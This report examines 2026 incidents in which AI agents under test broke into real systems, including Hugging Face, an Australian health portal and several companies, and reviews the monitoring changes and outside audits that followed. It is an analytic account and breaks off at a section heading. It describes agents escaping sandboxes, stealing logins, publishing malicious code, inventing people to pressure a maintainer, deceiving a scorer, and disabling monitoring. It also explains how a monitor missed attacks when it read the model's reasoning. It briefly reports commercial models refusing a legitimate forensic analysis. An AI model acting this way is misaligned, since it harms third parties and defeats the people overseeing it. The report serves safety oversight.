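Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. An alarm at OpenAI on 19 July concerned what agents were doing inside its own network, and nobody there yet connected this to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that it was probably responsible. Willison (2026) gives the same account in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

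OpenAI announced its role the following day but did not stop all training and use of the experimental model until 25 July. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running.

When Hugging Face investigated the breach, it first tried to analyse the records of the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It eventually used a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*.

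The same article describes another intrusion, into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on public health spending. During training, OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the model could not find the figure, it gained access to non-public parts of the service, ran commands there, and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says the model did not reach any patient records.

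| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible | 20 July | August |
| Time to discovery | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from discovery to notice | Same day | 10 to 40 days |

The time it took to discover the intrusions reflects OpenAI's monitoring. Nothing alerted OpenAI to the Medicare intrusion when it happened, and in the Hugging Face case, the missing information came from Hugging Face's own investigation. An intrusion that neither party notices can remain unknown until somebody searches old records, and two cases are not enough to estimate how many such intrusions there are.

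The delay in notifying Australia was a human failure. By August OpenAI had already dealt with the Hugging Face breach and knew that a victim needs to change any stolen passwords. It may have wanted to confirm the facts first, but it could have given a provisional warning. The company apologised on 28 September and admitted that it should have shared its first findings sooner. By a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the list of affected Australian institutions had grown from four to five. OpenAI is setting up a group of independent Australian experts to recommend, by the end of the year, better ways to report incidents.

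The Medicare case also weakens OpenAI's account of the July breach as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The Medicare task was a question about skin medicines, not a hacking test. In both cases, OpenAI trained a model to keep going and gave it a task it could not complete by the permitted means, and the model used other means.

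### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the shared software server from its research environment. It is moving risky work into stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should not let an agent out. It also plans to have its own models attack these defences regularly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company said on 18 August that it was rewriting its safety rules, and it paused some training while it worked on the safeguards.

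The change in monitoring goes further. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and other programs can check this chain of thought for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI is extending these checks to the training and testing of its frontier models, and eventually to all work in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop a test.

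OpenAI says that if this monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. The company made this estimate after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so the estimate is probably generous. The monitoring also depends on how well observers can follow a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's models had discussed their cheating openly in their chains of thought. If a future model left such plans out of its written reasoning, the monitors would have to rely on its actions alone.

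The new arrangements soon failed, at least in part. On 20 September an agent got out of its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Detection was much better than in June, but the response was slower than the new rule required. In early October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

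On 28 September OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede major training runs. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written such cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Requiring one before training makes sense after the July breach, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

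A safety case written before training is also harder to do well, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The argument has to rest on forecasts of what the model will be able to do and on the strength of whatever contains it. If OpenAI had written a safety case for resuming its tests on 7 July, it could have shown that it had closed the known flaws and withdrawn the shared login details, but not that the server had no other flaws or that a thousand cooperating agents would fail to find one. A sceptical reviewer might have asked about both and, with the authority to do so, delayed the restart.

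### Learning from failure, or falling behind

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", and its later actions are some evidence that it took the warning seriously. It published an embarrassing chronology, let outsiders read transcripts, and changed its monitoring within weeks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argued for the company that national safety requirements should be mandatory. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that every major lab has identified the same problem. METR's records partly support him, because they include 44 incidents in which agents from several developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Other companies have also had tests reach real systems by accident.

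California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of assuring the public that such tests were strictly controlled. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint states that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. More than 80 incidents does not mean more than 80 successful attacks, and some may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot judge the ones OpenAI has not published.

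The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, the company and the OpenAI Foundation. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. Fifteen states had also formed a coalition to demand more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). No regulator appears to have published a conclusion about the breach. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees the breach as the most serious test so far of the foundation committee that can halt releases.

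The dates support California's position on the period before 20 July. OpenAI had three clear chances to understand the problem, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and after the last one it repaired the server and carried on. The evidence from 20 July onward is more favorable to OpenAI. Detection time fell from weeks to minutes, and the company adopted a rule that would have stopped the June test if staff had followed it. But these changes came only after another company had suffered the damage, and the late notice to Australia and the two hours lost on 20 September show that OpenAI was still slow to decide what to do once it had detected a problem.

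OpenAI also had unusually good material to learn from. The agents discussed their plans openly, left a huge archive of messages, and made little effort to deceive people, though they did try to deceive the automated scorer. Their attack did limited damage, and Hugging Face noticed it. If more capable agents hid their reasoning and avoided doing anything a victim would notice, OpenAI might not learn of the first failure in time to prevent the next.

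## Safety tests that reached real systems by accident

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents, and by the next day it had found that its models had broken into three real organisations. Over the following two months OpenAI, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, disclosed further cases in which models under test had acted against real targets. All of these tests were meant to find out how dangerous a model was.

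### Why testers remove the safeguards

Testers often switch off the classifiers that block requests for help with hacking, as OpenAI did in July. They want to measure what the model can do without them, because capability thresholds refer to those abilities and anyone who stole the model or found a jailbreak could use them. They then set a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a machine on an invented network and retrieve hidden information.

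In a hacking test, testers tell a capable model to attack, and they remove what would normally stop it, so only the isolation of the test environment protects everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these tests also favour models that keep trying and find ways round obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times.

Irregular, a company that leading AI labs hire to test their models for security risks, does much of this work. It typically has 48 to 72 hours before a release to run thousands of simulations, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

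### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest was in April. All six took place in environments built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access.

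In four of the runs, the invented target happened to share its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In September Anthropic added that the model had copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software was available for less than an hour, but 15 real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that this target was real.

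Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of these transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic admits that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of such transcripts. The two victims it was able to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. If OpenAI had kept its own breach quiet, these intrusions might still be unknown.

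The review missed a January break-in because the AI agents Anthropic relied on to search the records overlooked a batch of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. In one of the tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

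### Who left the connection open

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and models from all three broke into real systems during its tests. Meta confirmed its case in the first week of August, when the news site The Information was reporting it. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited an unnamed source who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had also changed the victim's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery noted that Meta had not confirmed this or released a full report. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

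The other dates come from first-hand statements by Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) and AISI.

| Tests | When the models acted | When the developer or tester found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents, at Irregular | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, at Irregular | January | August | 9 September |
| OpenAI's incident, at Irregular | OpenAI gave no date | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
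| AISI's own tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Anthropic told Irregular and began to contact the three victims on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. AISI took longer, telling OpenAI on 3 August, six days after it discovered the problem and one day before both published. The long delays came before anyone knew about the problems, and once they knew, all of them moved faster than OpenAI did with the Australian health portal.

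The companies describe the cause differently. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular wrote that it had left internet access on unintentionally, and that its engineers had checked the invented company's name but missed a little-known website. But someone familiar with the matter told Axios that the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

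These accounts are compatible if Irregular's environments allowed internet access because some tests need it, Anthropic assumed its own tests had no access, and nobody checked. Irregular bears the most direct responsibility because it built the environments. But Anthropic wrongly told its models in their instructions that they were offline, and it could have tested the connection before starting.

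Irregular also says the problem began in a single test scenario. But in Anthropic's report, the first three incidents came from three different scenarios, all with the connection open, so a fault in the general set-up seems more likely. Irregular's post gives no dates and does not name who will make the repairs. A critic named Woodward told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

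Four competing developers had hired the same tester, so a weakness in its procedures affected all of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. A second testing firm might have made different mistakes, and comparing the two firms' results could have revealed the open connection.

### AISI's deliberate choice

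AISI's case was different because the institute had chosen the conditions. From 25 to 28 July, it ran seven models through two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. It wanted to see what the models could do with the resources a human attacker would have, and it let them download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in ten of the runs (about 8%).

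Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 44 clean runs do not show that the other models are safe, because by the rule for clean records their true rate could still be about 7%. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's model had left in public. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how often this would happen again.

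That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI knows of no harm from any of the runs, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. They responded much better than OpenAI did in June. However, they found the problem through general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began, and nobody was watching the tests as they ran.

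AISI deliberately allowed internet access, but it also made errors in setting up the test. Some instructions were wrong and led the agent to believe that the task was unsolvable within the permitted limits. As with OpenAI's unsolvable tasks, this probably pushed the agent towards forbidden methods. But AISI found that in some runs an agent behaved the same way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The instructions named the networks that agents could attack and some that they could not, but did not cover what agents could do on the open internet. AISI had not thought it necessary to spell this out for models with alignment training.

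The incidents at Irregular probably would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. At AISI, the connection worked as intended, but the institute misjudged what the models would do with it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Whether the models knew

On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). It had told the models that they were offline, and in their written reasoning they often described what they found as part of a simulation. By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

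The Mythos 5 case did most to change the diagnosis. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then argued that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Researchers later restarted the model from points within the run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

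Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic also found that the models were reckless, meaning that they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Opus 4.7 showed this most plainly when it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic had also taken some comfort in July because the newest of the three models, the research model, had stopped on its own. When researchers restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck.

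Models may behave better when they recognise a test, but in these incidents they behaved worse because, by their own account, they thought they were in one. Anthropic suspects training contributed, since models spend much of it in simulated environments and may assume they are in one when unsure. A model that considers an attack harmless in a simulation is dangerous if it cannot reliably tell a simulation from the real world.

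Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release may have made the misbehaviour worse. The company trained two versions, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. It released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable but which did slightly worse in alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. Its tests before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe.

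### What better procedure can fix

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. It soon resumed the internal ones but paused the external ones for several weeks, until it had added new safeguards. Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing was running again. Anthropic now has a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to get out of its environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks while it added similar protection to that training.

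Outside testers who work with its unreleased models under reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices:

- run hacking tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every test;
- have the model look for ways out of the sandbox first, under close supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- state in the instructions what the model may and may not attack;
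- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, but the claim of no access would then be false and would give the model a reason to treat real websites as fake.

AISI is making similar changes. Its staff will have to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. According to Semafor, Irregular has cut off internet access completely until it has a new way to keep models contained. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, monitoring and incident reports.

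There is a good case that these were ordinary mistakes. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping tested models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Its newer models also did better in a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, those two models always wrote that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how often they would act this way on real systems.

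But this kind of mistake does more damage as models improve. Anthropic began running hacking tests in February 2025, and an open connection would have mattered much less with a model too weak to break into anything. The tests had been safe partly because the models were limited, and testers did not notice in time that this protection had disappeared. Anthropic was working on security more generally. From April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It later admitted that this effort had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

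The new procedures will also have to work against stronger models. Isolation failed to contain OpenAI's agents in July. Monitoring is also difficult, because a program watching a hacking test has to pick out one forbidden attack among many permitted ones. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The new classifiers catch these incidents reliably, but Anthropic built them after it knew what had happened.

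Cutting off the internet during a test might also make a model seem less capable than it is, and its developer could then wrongly place it below a threshold. In CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular defends internet access as necessary for a full test of hacking ability, because real attackers use it. Testers could allow limited access under close watch, as AISI and Anthropic are considering, but they would then depend on the monitor again.

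Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like these, but that this may change as models become stronger. That seems right. For example, the check in which a model looks for ways out of its own sandbox is useful only if the model tries hard and reports what it finds, so testers would have to trust it on both points before they had finished testing it.

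## Outside checks: scorecards, embedded evaluators and audits

Most of what the public knows about the test accidents of 2026 comes from the organisations that ran the tests or built the models. To check their accounts, an outsider can read what a company publishes, go inside at its invitation, or use a law to demand entry.

### Grades based on public documents

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against a race to superhuman AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. FLI's staff use public documents and an optional company questionnaire to collect evidence on a fixed list of indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and whether it protects whistleblowers. A panel of independent experts then grades each company from A to F in six areas, and FLI averages the results.

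In the December 2025 edition, eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, got a D or D−. The lowest marks were for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. No company got more than a D in that category for the second edition in a row, though several of them say they are trying to build such systems.

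FLI picks the indicators and the reviewers, and it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, so it is not a neutral judge. But it publishes its evidence, so anyone who disputes a grade can check the basis for it. Secrecy is also a poor excuse for the low marks on loss of control, since a company with a convincing plan would have good reason to show it.

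*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) takes a narrower approach. It scores 16 companies on eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, including testing models before release, reporting on their limits, and protecting model weights from theft. Its detailed rubric gives credit only for behaviour that a company has disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

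A zero under this rule means that the researchers found no public evidence. The company may have had weak security, or it may have had good security and kept the details secret from thieves. The researchers reasonably concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their promises in a form that others can verify. But this conclusion also shows that the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company can raise its score by publishing a document about something it already does, and perhaps even about something it does badly.

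Two incidents in 2026 showed this weakness. OpenAI had the highest score for keeping its promises to the White House, but its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had the best overall grade in FLI's December index, but the next month one of its models attacked outside systems during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. No scorecard could have caught Anthropic's incident, because the evidence was in records that the company had not read.

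### Going inside at the company's invitation

Outside evaluators used to test AI models briefly before release. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since then. Outside testing later became common, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators still often got limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

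Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees now work inside the company as embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the access of an employee. They have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

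Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what it removed. These terms were negotiated. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

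Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest will carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore decide whether the public sees this outside opinion on one of the most serious dangers.

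Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he preferred the arrangement to nothing.

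He is right about the volume of material. After its test accidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Six evaluators, each reading one transcript a minute full-time for a year, would get through 720,000, or 0.15% of them. They will have to choose what to read, guided by software and advice from the lab's staff. Because they need that advice, an examiner who can ask an engineer in the corridor what worries her has a large advantage over one who is given a folder of documents.

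### What METR found about Anthropic's speed

METR's best-known findings about Anthropic came from a different arrangement, in which METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators and started well before them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The terms were also less favourable to METR, because Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public.

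METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It conducted about 15 interviews on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic considered relevant information too secret to share, according to extracts that thezvi published.

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The clearest published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range for the true acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, to account for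 uncertainties outside the statistical analysis, including whether progress on easily marked tasks reflects progress on messier ones.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, AI would add 0.8 and everything else 0.2. People still led the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

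Staff members' estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, they said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. Suppose researchers spend half of each project on work that AI speeds up 12 times, and half waiting for experiments that it doesn't speed up. A project that took 100 days would then take 54, so even if the staff's estimates are right, progress would less than double.

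Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord raised the best objection to the benchmark evidence. Ord's objection is that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run often produces a one-time jump in ability. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the latest year. If 5 of the 19 came from such a jump, the lasting rate is 14 points a year. That is 1.4 times the old rate, which is about the multiple Ord gets.

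Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish. METR likewise says that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That may well be true, but outsiders can't read the evidence that best answers the strongest objection.

The findings are more useful for checking Anthropic's own statements.

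| Source | Speed of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the company's private figures for that report | 1.97 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR's report, November, including unreleased models | 1.9 times on the index, and about 2 times overall |

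These figures are consistent, since 1.97 is both "at least 1.5" and "less than 2". But a reader of the August report would not have guessed that the company's own numbers put it within 2% of its threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The system cards also gave lower figures, partly because they left out stronger, unreleased models. An outsider needs to see private figures to find either problem.

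Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold. McCandlish had already promised an internal analysis of the question, so the company might have told them even without the report.

### The missing evidence

METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's redactions to METR's report on GPT-5 included longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato, who commented on the report for METR, said the redactions did not affect its conclusions.

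McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that explaining the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He is probably right about the second point, since publishing a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research makes little sense as a safety measure. But the company was about to sell shares to the public when it made this judgement, and the public could not tell whether the redacted details were dangerous or just embarrassing.

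Showing the full report to someone without publishing it could settle part of this. thezvi wants Congress to obtain it, if necessary through the subpoena that the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. Congressional committees already read classified material without publishing it.

The October agreement should help, because it limits redactions to categories defined in advance. How much it helps depends on whether those categories cover training methods and the causes of faster progress, which McCandlish plainly wants to keep from rivals.

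### OpenAI's matching pledge

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
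- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models while they train.

OpenAI calls the access "deep", and it includes source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and discussions with some staff, but it falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement would discourage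 most people from reporting a problem their managers would rather keep quiet.

Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The restriction on interviews matters more. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

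One advantage of the narrow assignments is that Apollo has to test definite claims. It will ask whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether observers could detect the reasoning behind it. The third answer depends on the fourth, because if a model can plan subversion without leaving readable traces, the absence of detected attempts is weak evidence that there were none.

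OpenAI told its critics that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. It linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI's reply did not mention Altman's pledge, which he concluded remained unfulfilled. His assessment seems fair, though the programme is useful and OpenAI had no legal duty to start it.

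### Checks a company cannot refuse

The voluntary accord dates from 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump and agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce it, but a company that ignores it risks bad publicity and the president's displeasure.

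The European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. It can demand documents from a company. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a risk to the whole Union, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can require a company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

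| Arrangement | Who checks | What they may see | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October agreement | METR, at Anthropic's invitation | Most internal systems, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | METR publishes its findings |
| OpenAI's November agreements | Four organisations that OpenAI chose | What OpenAI agrees each assessment needs | Apollo, for one, publishes its findings, within limits on evidence and interviews |
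| White House accord | An outside auditor | The company's safety controls | Bad publicity or political pressure |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents, the model and, if necessary, source code | Orders, fines, or removal from the European market |

The EU's powers look much stronger on paper, but they have gaps. A code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not define the term. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market. OpenAI never meant to release the experimental model involved in the Hugging Face breach, so it is unclear how far the Commission could have examined it beforehand. An embedded evaluator with good access might have seen the model months earlier.

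Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A company cannot put off a required audit in a bad year, as it could if auditors came only by invitation. But at the pace METR estimates, Anthropic would make progress before January 2028 that would have taken about 28 months at the old pace, and another two years' worth between annual audits. An auditor who examined only the models then in use would miss much of what the company had built since the last audit.

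Delay affects voluntary reviews too. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July. On 5 November, 16 weeks after that period ended, METR published its review of the section on automated research. By then Anthropic had completed further training runs. METR's other investigation, which ran until late October, was much more current because its staff worked with the company's live data.

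Compulsory access and continuous presence would work best together, as they do in the bank supervision that Anthropic cites. A resident examiner sees problems early, and the bank cannot remove the examiner for finding them. No AI company is currently subject to both.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies

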